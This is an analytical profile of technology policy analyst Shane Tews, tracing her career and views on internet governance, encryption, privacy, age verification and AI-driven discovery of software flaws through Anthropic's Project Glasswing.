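# Shane Tews on AI, cybersecurity and internet governance

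## Who Shane Tews is and where she sets out her views

Shane Tews is an American technology policy analyst and a nonresident senior fellow at the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a centre-right think tank in Washington. She works there on cybersecurity, privacy, artificial intelligence and internet governance (who runs the internet's shared systems, and under what rules). She hosts AEI's interview podcast "Explain to Shane" and heads a strategic advisory firm, Logan Circle Strategies. Much of her reputation comes from explaining technology to politicians. Carlton Fields' cybersecurity podcast *No Password Required* billed her as "the Person Who Explained the Internet to Capitol Hill" when she was a guest in 2026.

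Her recent writing includes articles on Project Glasswing, the programme through which the AI company Anthropic gives selected organisations a model unusually good at finding software flaws. She has also spent years on the older debate over how the internet should be run. But most of what AEI publishes under her name consists of conversations with other people, so the views in it are not always hers.

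### From the Bush White House to AEI

Tews comes from Lincoln, Nebraska, and graduated from American University in Washington in 1988, according to *Shane Tews* on ICANNWiki, a reference site on the people and organisations behind internet addresses. She worked on George H. W. Bush's election campaign and then joined his administration. From 1989 to 1991 she worked at the Department of Transportation, where she handled the secretary's scheduling and then relations with Congress, according to the dated list in Constituting America's *Shane Tews*. Short biographies tend to start her career with her next job, in the White House, where she was deputy associate director in the Office of Cabinet Affairs from 1991 to 1992. She helped introduce the staff there to modems, according to Carlton Fields.

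From 1992 to 1995 she was legislative director for Gary Franks, a Republican congressman from Connecticut. She then spent two years in government relations at Citizens for a Sound Economy, a free-market think tank. After that she spent four years at the Distilled Spirits Council, the liquor producers' trade body, where she lobbied on taxes, advertising and other regulation.

Her internet career began in 2001, when Verisign hired her. Verisign runs the master registries for web addresses ending in .com and .net, and at that time it also ran .org. Tews told Forcepoint, a security software company, that the move came about because a previous job had taught her the commerce clause, the part of the US Constitution that gives Congress power over trade between the states. She probably meant her job in the liquor business, where every state has different rules. Verisign wanted someone to explain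 to regulators and legislators how the internet was going to work. She seems to regard the present rush over AI as a bit of a "redo" of those years, though the wording is uncertain because the transcript has "redoubt", and it also has "Internet commerce clause" for what must be "interstate". She also mentioned buying golf clubs labelled as AI-enabled and said she had no idea how that worked.

She stayed at Verisign until 2012 and rose to vice president of global public policy and government relations. According to IGF's *Shane Tews*, a biography for the UN's Internet Governance Forum, she represented the company before American and foreign officials and worked with international bodies on rules for electronic commerce. She was also a regular at conferences. ICANNWiki records her at workshops of the 2010 Internet Governance Forum and on a January 2011 panel called "Who Will Govern the Net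 in 2020?" She therefore learned internet governance inside a company with a direct commercial stake in it, which is relevant to her arguments about who should be in charge.

After Verisign, she became a principal and chief policy officer at 463 Communications, a firm that advises technology companies on internet policy. She held that post until 2015 and stayed on as an outside consultant to the firm, by then renamed Vrge, until 2019.

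It is less clear when she joined AEI. *Shane Tews*, a biography from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), lists her as a visiting fellow at AEI while she was still consulting for Vrge, so she had joined by 2019. The Internet Governance Forum's 2019 biography gives her the same title and describes her as in charge of the internet governance and cybersecurity programme at AEI's technology policy centre. By 2022, when she appeared at IGF-USA, the forum's American offshoot, she was a nonresident senior fellow. She still holds that post, and "nonresident" means that she does so alongside other work.

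### Her other posts

Tews's main other work is at Logan Circle Strategies, where she has been president since 2014. *Shane Tews*, her contributor biography on the national security law site Lawfare, lists the role as current. According to the Internet Governance Forum's biography, the firm helps clients coordinate their approach to technology and cybersecurity policy around the world.

She also chairs the board of TechFreedom, a think tank that generally argues against heavy regulation of technology. This is the easiest of her board posts to confirm, because TechFreedom's *About* page lists her as chairman.

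Tews has a senior seat on the board of the Internet Education Foundation, but sources differ on her exact title. The foundation is a charity whose projects include the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy, a forum that holds debates for Congress and takes no position on bills. The academy's *Our Board of Directors* lists her as vice chair of the foundation, and Constituting America dates that role to 2011, after seven years as an ordinary board member. However, the speaker who opened the February 2025 State of the Net conference, which the foundation oversees, called her "my board chair", though the speaker may have been using the title loosely.

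Tews is on the board of SeedAI, a nonprofit concerned with AI policy, according to her own biographies published by Constituting America and by ICANN, the body that coordinates the internet's naming system. Both also list a post at the Washington chapter of the Internet Society, but she is chair in the Constituting America biography and vice chair in ICANN's. Neither biography is dated, and the two differ presumably because one is older. She formerly held seats at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and at the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association.

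### "Explain to Shane"

AEI started the podcast in 2020, according to the *Explain to Shane* (2020) page in Apple's podcast directory, where a listener had reviewed it by 23 October that year. The show had reached 145 episodes by mid-June 2026, and a new one has come out about every two weeks this autumn. Most episodes run 30 to 45 minutes.

AEI says it makes the show because technology debates "won't be productive without an understanding of how the technology in question works". Tews therefore interviews people from the industry, among others, and asks them to explain their field. In summer 2025, AEI's episodes included Ram Mohan on domain names, Matt Boulos on users' access to their own data, and Harold Furchtgott-Roth on the airwaves. Furchtgott-Roth once sat on the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates them. In autumn 2026, Tews covered American broadband, then age verification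 (checking a user's age before giving access to a site or app), online scams and Serbia's mobile network.

Her guests on AI have little in common with one another:

- Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University who works on the ethics of technology, was a guest in 2023.
- Robert Atkinson and David Moschella came on in 2024 to talk about their book on exaggerated fears of technology, and AEI's *Explain to Shane* notes for the episode promised a look at the "hidden benefits of AI".
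- Father Paolo Benanti, a theologian who advises the Vatican on AI, discussed its psychological, philosophical and religious implications in AEI's *AI, Governments, and God (with Father Paolo Benanti)* (2025), released that June.
- Bojan Tunguz, founder of the company TabulAI, talked in July 2025 about education and work in an age of generative AI, and about why institutions have been so slow to respond.

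"Adapting to the AI Era (with Bojan Tunguz and Brent Orrell)", from July 2025, had only one guest, Tunguz, although the title names two people. Orrell, a senior fellow at AEI, asked the questions alongside Tews, according to AEI's description.

Tews invites guests she thinks are worth an hour of her listeners' time, but an invitation is poor evidence that she agrees with them. A priest who wants AI to remain centred on human beings and an author who thinks people worry too much about technology could hardly both be speaking for her. The same caution applies to Atkinson, although he founded the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, on whose board she used to sit.

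### Whose opinion is it?

The written versions of Tews's podcast interviews can be mistaken for essays setting out her own views. AEI usually follows an episode with an edited and shortened transcript, in which Tews asks and the guest answers, and publishes it on its blog, AEIdeas, under her name alone. In *Who Will Build Serbia's 5G Future?* (2026), published eleven days after the podcast on the same subject, Tews talks to Petar Ivić about Serbia's choice of Western suppliers for its next mobile network. *Why Is It So Hard to Stay Safe Online?* (2026) came out a week after her episode with Greg Oslan. The titles sound like those of opinion pieces, and AEI's technology centre lists the interviews as articles, alongside essays that argue a case. Her interview about cryptocurrency with Marc Boiron and Nicoletta Kolpakov appears there next to an essay attacking the idea of "safety by design".

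*Social Media Bans for Kids: Do They Work?* (2026) is an interview with Josh Tabish, but it lists Tews as its only author, which makes her easy to misquote. The answers to the title's question are Tabish's, and citing them as "Tews argues" would be a mistake, even if they fit her own views.

The one-line summary at the top usually shows whether a piece is an interview or an article of her own. Interview summaries use some version of "Shane is joined by", while summaries of her own articles make an argument. The summary of *The PHP Cyber Incident Shows that Congress Needs to Patch Its Own Code* (2026), for example, sets out what members of Congress should pass and by when. She publishes far fewer of these articles than interviews. Between 8 October and 30 November 2026, AEI published nine items by her: four podcast episodes, four pieces that were evidently written versions of those episodes,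 and the PHP article, which was the only one that was hers alone.

Her appearances on other people's programmes partly fill the gap, because there she is answering the questions. These include the Forcepoint interview and "No Password Required", which Cyber Florida, the state cybersecurity centre, also carries as *Episode 74*. What she asserts as host of her own show counts too, but her questions are weaker evidence, since a good interviewer raises objections she does not share.

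### How far "light-touch" describes her

Light-touch regulation means relying on existing law, voluntary standards and narrow rules for demonstrated harms, instead of broad rules or licences set in advance. The term has become the usual name for one side of the American debate over AI. Truth on the Market's *Guardrails, Not Roadblocks* (2026), a commentary on the Trump administration's proposals for AI legislation, approvingly quotes Kristian Stout, another contributor to the site, who describes them as a light-touch approach "focused on harms rather than speculative risks". It also calls for Congress to set one federal baseline so that companies do not face fifty sets of state rules. A light-touch approach in this sense can therefore include new legislation, and sometimes requires it.

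Tews favors regulating outcomes rather than inputs. A rule about outcomes might punish a bank whose software turns down loan applicants because of their race, while a rule about inputs would limit what kind of model the bank may use or require approval before it switches the software on. The hosts of "No Password Required" summarize her view as being that regulating outcomes is "the only sensible approach to technology governance", and that the United States and the European Union start from fundamentally different ideas about innovation. The wording is the hosts', so "only" may be stronger than anything she said. Her position is close to the definition above and to that of TechFreedom, the think tank whose board she chairs, which says it wants simple rules "that focus on clear harms" and leave people free to experiment.

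In the same interview she called a national privacy law long overdue, so she disagrees with anyone who takes light-touch to mean that Congress should not legislate. Such a law would normally bind companies before anyone had shown that a particular one had done harm, which makes it hard to call narrow. A supporter of the federal baseline could reply that one national law is lighter than a different law in every state. Which view is right depends on what the law would contain.

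She is just as impatient with Congress for being slow to vote on renewing the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which protects companies from certain lawsuits when they share information about cyberattacks with one another and with the government. In the PHP article, Tews wrote that renewing the act before its deadline of 11 December 2026 "should be at the top of [Congress's] legislative list". Her position fits easily with the light-touch label because the act doesn't require companies to share anything.

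## Who sets the rules online: internet governance, privacy and age checks

Computers on the internet find one another by numeric address, and the domain name system (DNS) is the directory that turns a name such as aei.org into the right number. The directory starts with a short master list, the root, which points to the registry for each ending, such as .com or Serbia's .rs. Each registry keeps the records for the names under its ending. ICANN, a non-profit corporation in California, coordinates the root, decides whether to add new endings and signs contracts with the companies that run most endings. It has no authority over what people put on their websites.

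ICANN makes policy through multistakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers, civil society groups and governments work out the rules together, with governments mainly advising. Russia and China, among others, have long wanted states to hold these powers, usually through the United Nations, where governments vote and everyone else has at most a minor role. A common complaint about ICANN's model is that it favours those who can afford to attend regularly. Tews said in Forcepoint's *Navigating AI Policy*, a two-part podcast interview from autumn 2025, that she has been to more than 50 ICANN meetings. Few people manage to attend that many without the support of an employer like Verisign.

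Tews's approach to AI rules comes from internet governance. She told Forcepoint that she would like international AI policy to start as internet policy did, with guidance and "rules of the road" that have not yet become formal standards. But the example she then gave weakens her case, because it shows how voluntary guidance fails once people gain by ignoring it. Website owners have long used a small file called robots.txt to ask automated programs not to copy their pages, and polite operators complied. AI agents, she said, are now "brute forcing right through that", and engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes the internet's technical standards, are trying to work out an answer with copyright holders. She advised publishers to give up on what AI companies have already taken and protect new work.

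Companies' terms of service contain most of the rules that ordinary users encounter. Tews calls herself a "free marketer capitalist" and thinks Google and Apple may refuse content they don't want, since nobody has to use their products. She applied this even when Apple removed an app after a request from the federal government, describing the removal as Apple's decision about its own customers. That seems too generous, because a request from a government that regulates the company isn't an ordinary business consideration. She was more tentative about Bluesky, a social network designed to let users take their followers and posts elsewhere. She likes the idea but worries that it will reinforce people's existing political bubbles.

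### Closed national internets

Digital sovereignty is a state's claim to control the data, networks and online services that people use within its borders. When Forcepoint's hosts asked whether countries were becoming walled gardens, each with its own closed internet, Tews answered, "I think we are." She understands the appeal but thinks many governments have misunderstood the technology. In Sri Lanka, people told her that the country would build its own cloud and keep all its information local. They were actually going to buy the service from an existing provider, and she couldn't see where a small island would find the electricity for a large server farm. She learned that the plan's main promoter worked for a consulting firm.

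This is a good argument against a badly planned cloud, but it might not apply to a country with cheap power and its own engineers. Her objection to the Russian version is more fundamental. She said Russian diplomats ask the UN to help them defend their homeland against cyber threats when they are really walling their own citizens off from the global internet. For the same reason, she was suspicious of the UN cybercrime treaty, which governments had signed in Vietnam shortly before the interview. She admitted that she hadn't read it, and said she would first check whether Russia and China had signed and oppose it if they had. That shortcut may work more often than not, but it doesn't show what the treaty requires.

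Tews accepts national security as a reason to avoid some foreign technology. She never installed TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, because friends who had chaired congressional committees told her not to, and she trusted their advice without knowing why they gave it.

Mobile networks raise the same problem, and there it is harder to undo. An operator depends on its equipment supplier for repairs and software updates for many years, so a government that distrusts the supplier's home country has reason to care who wins the contract. Serbia, the subject of Tews's November 2026 interview with Petar Ivić, is an example. GMF (2025), a German Marshall Fund report, maps China's presence in Serbian technology and treats network infrastructure as one of five layers where Chinese companies may have a foothold. Serbia's regulator sold 5G frequencies to three operators in November 2025, according to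 the European Commission's *Serbia* (2025). One of them, Telekom Srbija, uses base stations from Sweden's Ericsson and Finland's Nokia, as its management told Capacity's *Telecoms at the crossroads of global and regional change*. Newsmax Balkans' *5G Network Will Be Crucial for the Development of the Digital Ecosystem* reports that the European Investment Bank is helping Telekom Srbija build the network. Governments, banks and a few large companies made these decisions, and no internet body had a vote.

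### Encryption

Tews is firmest on encryption, which scrambles a message so that only the sender and the recipient can read it. Police and intelligence agencies have often asked for a "backdoor" that would let them read messages when they have legal permission. Discussing Britain's secret order to Apple, which became public only through a leak, she told Forcepoint that the idea is "insane". She argues that criminals and foreign spies will attack any backdoor until they get in, so nobody can build one that only the authorities can use.

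Her best evidence that this fear isn't hypothetical is the Salt Typhoon hack, in which Chinese hackers got into American phone companies. According to Tews, they collected officials' information through a portal that the government had required the carriers to keep. Jeff Greene, then at CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, advised people to encrypt their messages, because the hackers couldn't read encrypted messages even if they stole them. An advocate of lawful access could reply that encryption also stops a detective with a warrant from reading messages, a drawback Tews did not address.

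### America, Europe and a national privacy law

*The Global Rulebook*, a podcast episode from the Center for Strategic and International Studies with Tews as the guest, compares America's market-driven approach with Europe's rights-based one and discusses whether the two can still share a set of rules. On Forcepoint's programme, a host invited her to blame European regulation for Europe's shortage of big technology companies, quoting an article of hers that lists 20 American companies and one European company among the 25 most valuable.

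Tews talked about banking instead, citing Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, whose report on Europe's economy called for changes to its financial system. American venture capitalists expect perhaps one company in ten to succeed, and that one pays for the failures. European finance isn't set up to take such risks, she said, so Europeans with good ideas bring them to the United States. If she is right, repealing European technology rules would help European companies less than critics of those rules tend to suggest. She also said she wants European partners and would help Europe build a "homegrown stake".

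Tews criticises Europe's privacy rules, saying that they pull the United States in directions Europe chooses and that European authorities apply them unevenly. California's law is becoming the country's data protection law by default, which is partly why she wants a national law. She sees less need for new laws on AI, because most of what people fear from it is already illegal, and would look only for gaps in existing law.

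She uses "data protection" to mean something narrower than privacy, which she called "a feeling" and hard to regulate. She had recently looked up her home on a public website in Washington and found eight email addresses listed for her, each with a score for how well it worked. Two weren't hers. She stressed that AI had nothing to do with it. She is particularly annoyed by companies that pass data on to others. She once agreed to something while refinancing her mortgage, and a lender she has no interest in now keeps calling. She suggested a simple label on each app with the three or five things most likely to alarm a user. But she also joked that an app could announce "I'm going to sell your data to the devil" and most people would still agree in return for a 10 per cent discount. If so, a label won't do much, which strengthens the case for a law that limits the sale of data.

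### What an age check gives away

Age verification brings Tews's concern about data into conflict with the safety of children. The easiest method is to ask users their age, but children lie. The alternatives are to require an official document or to estimate age from something such as a face, and these differ a good deal in what the user has to disclose.

| Method | What the user hands over | What the site learns | What can stay on a server |
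|---|---|---|---|
| Uploaded ID | A photo of a driving licence or passport, often with a selfie | Date of birth, and usually everything else on the document | The whole document: name, address, number and photo |
| Face estimate | A photo or short video | A likely age | The face, unless the company deletes it |
| Mobile ID | A digitally signed answer from the phone | Whether the user is over 18 | The answer, and in some designs a record of where the user showed the ID |

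When a user uploads an identity document, the site or a contractor reads the date of birth, checks that the document looks genuine, and then has a copy of it, whereas a barman who checks a licence hands it back. Tews objects to this method most, because "you have to gather more information to know less information." Companies may promise to delete the copies, but she thinks most don't, and the collection becomes a "honey pot" for thieves. She said children's data is especially valuable because it is "really clean". A thief can use it to build a credit profile, and the victim may not learn of a home loan in their name until they apply to college.

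The risk of theft is also real. In September 2026 Mike Masnick wrote in Techdirt's *age assurance* coverage that a breach at an ID-scanning company had exposed 153 million scans of driving licences, with 400,000 more added on the day the news came out. He concluded that no age verification is safe. The breach is strong evidence against keeping scans, but it doesn't show whether methods that never make a scan are safe.

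Many adults refuse to upload an ID. In a study that Lin presented at a privacy conference, about 75 per cent of participants asked for a government ID did not complete the check. Documents still give the strongest assurance of age, according to the Virginia Division of Legislative Services' *Bill Study* (2026), but they exclude people who don't have them.

A face scan avoids that problem and doesn't require a name. Software estimates the person's age by comparing the image with faces of known age. The digital rights group EFF warns that these estimates are often wrong, that the errors can worsen racial bias and that users may have no direct way to challenge a result. If a company keeps the images and they leak, users can't change their faces as they would a password. The method is also least reliable near the legal age limit, where accuracy matters most, because a 15-year-old and a 16-year-old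 look much the same.

With a mobile ID, by contrast, a state agency that already knows the holder's date of birth puts a signed digital document on the phone. A site asks whether the user is over 18, the holder approves the request, and the phone sends back "yes" with a signature that the site can check. The name, address and exact birthday never leave the phone. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On the Internet, No One Knows You're a Dog* argues that such techniques now let people prove their age and stay anonymous. But California's privacy agency has said that there is currently "no privacy-protective way to determine whether a consumer is a child", according to MLex (2025).

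Both could be right, because proving that someone is an adult is easier than finding out who is a child. A mobile ID suits a pornography site but is less useful to a social network that has to admit 16-year-olds and keep out 15-year-olds, because many teenagers have no official ID. Borrowed phones are also a problem. Bellovin (2025), a computer scientist, points out that the site has to know whether the person presenting a credential is its rightful owner, and that users have to trust the verifying company's database.

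Tews's 2025 remark about gathering more to know less is therefore a weak objection to a well-designed mobile ID, which lets a site gather almost nothing. She later discussed mobile IDs and foreign age verification laws with Scott Vien, Harry Oppenheimer and Paul Lekas in *Can We Verify Age Without Giving Up Our Privacy?* (2026).

### The Parents Over Platforms Act

Congress has been arguing about where age checks should happen. Representatives Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat, and Erin Houchin, a Republican, introduced the Parents Over Platforms Act in late 2025. It would require app stores to tell developers each user's age range so that developers could adjust their apps for children, according to Auchincloss's office in *Reps. Auchincloss, Houchin introduce Bipartisan Parents Over Platforms Act* (2025). A developer would learn that a user is a young teenager, for example, without needing a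 birthday or an identity document.

The App Store Accountability Act, a stricter rival to the Parents Over Platforms Act, would require large app stores to verify ages and link each minor's account to a parent's, according to the *App Store Accountability Act* summary from Sen. Lee's office. In *The Gateway to Tech Is the App Store*, the American Center for Law and Justice (ACLJ), a conservative legal group that prefers the stricter bill, complains that the Parents Over Platforms Act relies on children to report their own age, and that about 30 per cent of them would lie. Auchincloss (2026), in *Families deserve a fair shot at protecting children online*, describes parents as the ones in control. The ACLJ thinks "Big Tech" is pushing the Auchincloss bill, while Auchincloss names Meta as the lobbyist for its rival.

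Senators Jerry Moran and Jacky Rosen introduced a Senate version on 20 April 2026, and it went to the Commerce Committee. As of early May, neither chamber had passed the bill, according to The Lobby News' *Parents Over Platforms Act* (2026). The House has passed another child-safety bill, the KIDS Act, according to CEI's *Hopping the fence*. The states have moved faster. In July, Petz (2026) reported on the Fox News podcast *Extra* that the Supreme Court was letting a Texas law take effect. The law requires age verification and parental controls in app stores.

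Tews discussed the Parents Over Platforms Act on Crosstabs, a podcast by two Republican advisers in Oregon, but the episode's published description does not indicate whether she supports it. An age range with no document behind it would fit her dislike of collecting data, but the bill would also tell companies how to build their products, which she usually opposes. She has been sceptical of earlier federal bills on the subject. In 2024 she explained in NTD's *Concerns Over Free Speech About Senate Bills* why she expected two child-safety bills with bipartisan Senate support to fail in the House. That Congress ended without a House vote on either.

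### Bans for under-16s

Supporters of mandatory age checks don't claim that they are foolproof. The Institute for Family Studies' *How to Get Age Verification Right* argues that a check "need only be better than the destructive online free-for-all" children have now, and that technology companies have little interest in restricting access unless the law makes them. Littlejohn (2026) adds that age verification, once thought technically infeasible and constitutionally dubious, is becoming standard for pornography, gambling and online alcohol sales. The Trump administration's Federal Trade Commission is also in favour. In the FTC's *Age Verification Workshop Transcript*, an official calls age verification an "increasingly important means of protecting children online".

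The best argument for a ban, though, is that it also applies to other people's children. A parent who keeps a 13-year-old off Instagram may also be cutting the child off from every friend who is on it. If the law keeps the whole class off, that problem mostly disappears. A columnist and mother of three in the Jewish World Review admits that workarounds exist but still wants age limits, because they help "the parent on the fence" decide where to draw the line.

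Since 10 December 2025, Australia has required ten platforms, including Instagram, TikTok and YouTube, to take "reasonable steps" to keep under-16s from having accounts or face fines of up to A$49.5 million, according to Techdirt's *age verification* coverage. The eSafety Commissioner reported that platforms deactivated more than 4 million accounts in the first month. An opponent of bans writing for ArcaMax quotes less encouraging figures from the same regulator. About 70 per cent of parents whose children had accounts on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok before the ban said that the child still had access. Complaints about cyberbullying and image-based abuse in January and February 2026 were much the same as a year earlier.

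Two months of complaints is thin evidence, and a supporter could argue that if 30 per cent of those children lost access, the ban is already better than no ban. But a partial ban loses its best argument, because a child who obeys is as isolated as before if most of the class is still on Instagram. Bursztyn, Duckworth and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Social Media Bans*, suggest that compliance is hard to sustain when too few people comply to make it socially attractive. In their study, it fell to about 5 per cent two months later. In the United States, researchers at Georgia Tech compared two states that require age checks with one that doesn't, and found low compliance by websites and checks that users could get around.

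It is also unknown how much an effective ban would help. A 2026 review covered 40 randomised experiments on cutting back social media, and none included anyone under 16, according to ScienceBlog. The results for adults were small, mixed or nil. Neither supporters nor opponents of a ban therefore have proof of whether it would help.

Before Tews discussed the spread of these bans with Josh Tabish in September 2026, she had told Forcepoint that her advice to parents was "Don't give your kid a phone," or at least don't put Instagram on it. She had grown so tired of hearing that companies should offer parental controls that she wrote a report listing the ones they already offer. *Rebuffing “Clever Kids, Clueless Parents” Mentality*, by her AEI colleague Calvert (2026), makes the same argument and adds that minors have a First Amendment right to see lawful material, so courts should not accept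 restrictions on the theory that parents are too clueless to use the tools. An article in AEI's collection objects that the European and Australian rules shift responsibility from users to platforms.

This reply is strongest on privacy and free speech, since a setting on a child's phone doesn't require every adult to show an ID. It is weaker on the problem of friends who are still online, because parental controls can't take them offline. It also depends on parents finding and using the settings, and Tews is not optimistic about that. Later in the same interview, she said that people "don't want to be educated consumers" and called this "our first challenge".

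## When AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them

Fixing a vulnerability, a flaw in software that an attacker can use, normally takes several people. Whoever finds it tells the software's maker privately. The maker checks that the flaw is real, writes a patch (a correction to the code), tests it and releases it. Every organisation that runs the software then has to install the patch, usually after checking that it doesn't break something else. According to Anthropic's May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026), the finder by convention keeps the details secret for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a patch if one comes out sooner. The delay gives users time to update before attackers learn what to look for.

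Many users waste that time. Tews said in June that she refuses to fix her relatives' phones until they have updated the software. She was moderating *AI Cybersecurity After the Executive Order* (2026), a Congressional Internet Caucus panel for congressional staff. The system worked tolerably well because serious flaws were hard to find, so makers and users had only a few to deal with at once. Ari Schwartz, a cybersecurity specialist at the law firm Venable, told the panel about a company that had about 50 flaws to patch urgently two years ago and now, with AI, finds 40 a day. He called this a 300-fold increase, which fits if the 50 was a yearly total. The figure is second-hand and comes from one unnamed company, but it illustrates the problem. The company has to write and test far more patches, its customers have to install them, and an attacker with a similar tool may find the same flaws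 before either has finished.

### Technical debt

Tews was already worried about unrepaired software two years earlier. In *Inside Tech's $2 Trillion Technical Debt* (2024), she interviewed Ken Silva, who has been chief technology officer and chief security officer at several companies. Technical debt is the accumulated cost of old or hastily written software that nobody has repaired or replaced. Tews cited Wall Street Journal figures that clearing the debt would cost $1.52 trillion, and that cyberattacks, breakdowns and the upkeep of outdated systems cost the United States $2.41 trillion a year.

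If both figures were right and the debt caused all of those losses, clearing it would pay for itself in about eight months. It is hard to believe that so many companies would pass that up, so the annual figure probably includes costs that new software wouldn't remove. Silva suspected the true cost was even higher, but he called it "close to unmeasurable".

He was more convincing on why the debt builds up. Engineers get credit for adding features, not for fixing bugs, and customers can delay changes. His start-up once wanted to stop supporting Internet Explorer, which Microsoft was abandoning, but its largest customer ran it on hundreds of thousands of desktops and needed years to update them. Patches also don't help organisations that fail to install them. Silva said attackers compromised more than 40,000 Cisco devices in 2023 through a flaw that Cisco had already fixed, because fewer organisations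 had installed the fix than he had hoped.

### Tews's warning about old software

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting software flaws. It didn't release Mythos to the public. According to its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic gave access through the project to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organisations so that they could repair their systems first.

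Tews responded on 20 April with *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Is a Warning* (2026). She argues that companies and governments have long shipped software quickly and put off repairs, often indefinitely. They got away with it because finding a flaw in an obscure old system usually took an attacker more effort than it was worth. Mythos removes that protection by finding flaws easily and combining them into working attacks. Repairs can't keep up, because small teams of volunteers maintain much of the shared code and changing one part of an old system may break another. She also expects rival companies, foreign states and criminals to acquire the same capability, so Glasswing's partners have only a temporary head start.

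Her evidence is Anthropic's report of thousands of serious flaws and a Reuters report that the model had prompted talks among the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and bank executives. The talks show that officials were alarmed, but not how exposed the banks are. She concludes that the United States should treat modernising software as a core part of its resilience policy, but she doesn't say who should pay, or whether the law should make a hospital replace a system that still works. This is a serious gap, because without a mandate or money the hospital has the same reasons to wait as before, and a mandate would be the kind of rule about inputs that she usually opposes.

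Anthropic's examples support her description of the model. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system, and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg, in a line that automated tests had run five million times. It also combined several flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, to take full control of a machine. However, replacing old software would leave much of the problem in place, because well-maintained software has flaws too. OpenBSD is known for its security, and Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a new version of Firefox while testing Mythos.

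The best evidence for her claim about slow repairs appeared a month after the article. By late May Anthropic had used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can use and which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic gave these numbers for the flaws that Mythos rated high or critical, the two most serious grades:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
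| Checked by outside security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and still rated high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers (including some unchecked) | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Maintainers had patched about 14 per cent of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more patches within the 90 days and thought it had missed some that had already been made. It also admitted that it was adding to the work of already overloaded maintainers, some of whom asked it to slow down.

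Tews goes too far in calling repair "stubbornly human". Companies used a publicly available Anthropic model to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, largely because they were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers. Schwartz told the panel that AI can now help a company rewrite its entire code base, although he had heard that this costs more than finding the flaws. AI may therefore reduce the cost of clearing technical debt, even though it may also make that debt more dangerous.

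Her prediction that others would catch up seems right so far. OpenAI announced a similar programme, Daybreak, in May. Kate Charlet of Google told the June panel that the company had just reported the first case it had seen of an attacker using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about or hasn't fixed.

### Should industry lead?

In *AI Cybersecurity Can't Wait for Washington* (28 May 2026), Tews considers who should organise the defence. Her premise is that threats change within hours while regulation moves in slow cycles. She argues that the companies that build the models are the first to understand a new risk and can act on it without waiting for a public consultation.

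Her main evidence is one decision by Anthropic. Glasswing's partners originally had to keep their findings inside the programme. In May Anthropic let them share findings, tools and fixes with other companies, regulators, open-source maintainers and the public. "The fix must travel with the flaw," Tews wrote, adding that it took an AI company, not a federal agency, to make this happen. (Her article has partners sharing "three vulnerability findings", which is probably a typing error, since press accounts of the new terms mention no such limit.)

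Tews sees a role for government. She thinks its testing agreements with AI developers are a step in the right direction, and she wants Washington to be a "fast-follow partner". It would continuously receive warnings from industry, turn proven practices into standards and set minimum requirements to prevent the worst outcomes.

One decision is weak evidence for a rule about who should lead, and this one reflects less well on industry than Tews suggests. She acknowledges that the partners had asked for the secrecy, and ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws* quotes Anthropic saying the same. So after about five weeks, Anthropic was lifting a restriction that industry had wanted. The new terms also let each partner decide what to disclose, according to Quartz (2026), so a partner can share a flaw without sharing the fix.

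Tews also writes that all this happened "entirely within the industry", but other accounts seem to contradict this. The Pentagon was in the programme, according to Tech Brew's *Mythos was built behind closed doors. Now everyone’s on notice*, and Anthropic had been discussing Mythos with federal officials since at least April. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company added about 150 organisations to the programme on 2 June, after several weeks of work with partners, maintainers and the US government. Officials were therefore involved, though this doesn't prove that they asked for the change in May.

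Some people in industry also have doubts about industry leadership. Elizabeth Chernow of Comcast, the cable and broadband company, told the June panel that no single company can understand all 16 sectors of critical infrastructure and how they depend on one another. She wants a public and accountable process for deciding who gets early access to a model like Mythos.

Tews told the panel that she once learned Chinese hackers were inside AEI's computer systems and raised it with Arthur Brooks, then the institute's president. He replied, "Cool, they're reading our papers," and she couldn't get him to care. The story also counts against her argument, because an organisation that sees nothing to lose won't spend much on security, however fast the AI companies move. The minimum requirements she proposes might deal with that, but she doesn't say what they should be.

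### Liability and the 2015 law

Industry can lead only if companies tell one another what they find, but a company that admits to a flaw may give evidence to someone who wants to sue it. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 is meant to reduce that risk. It shields companies from antitrust claims and other lawsuits when they share threat information, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). It also exempts what they give the government from freedom of information requests.

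*Is AI Moving Too Quickly for Cybersecurity?* (2026), the written version of Tews's August episode with Evan Swarztrauber, raises an objection to such protection. Companies neglected security for years because they wanted to win customers, and they have less reason to improve if the law shields them. The protection can sound like "As long as I go to confession, I can keep sinning." Perhaps the threat of a lawsuit would finally make them fix their products.

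It's unclear which speaker raised that objection. The episode was made jointly with another podcast, The Center Edge, and the transcript names the speakers only in the first exchange. Some of the later answers closely resemble Tews's April article.

The reply is that companies won't come forward without protection. A customer or shareholder could sue for negligence, a state attorney general could step in, and the claims could spread to every business that uses the product. Prem Trivedi of New America's Open Technology Institute told the June panel that he largely agrees with industry on this, though not on everything in technology policy.

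The confession objection is stronger against a general amnesty than against this law, which protects the sharing of information about threats. If a company leaves a known flaw unrepaired and a customer loses money, sharing a warning shouldn't erase the customer's complaint about the missing repair. The secrecy is harder to defend, because customers can't sue over neglect, or take their business elsewhere, if they never hear about it.

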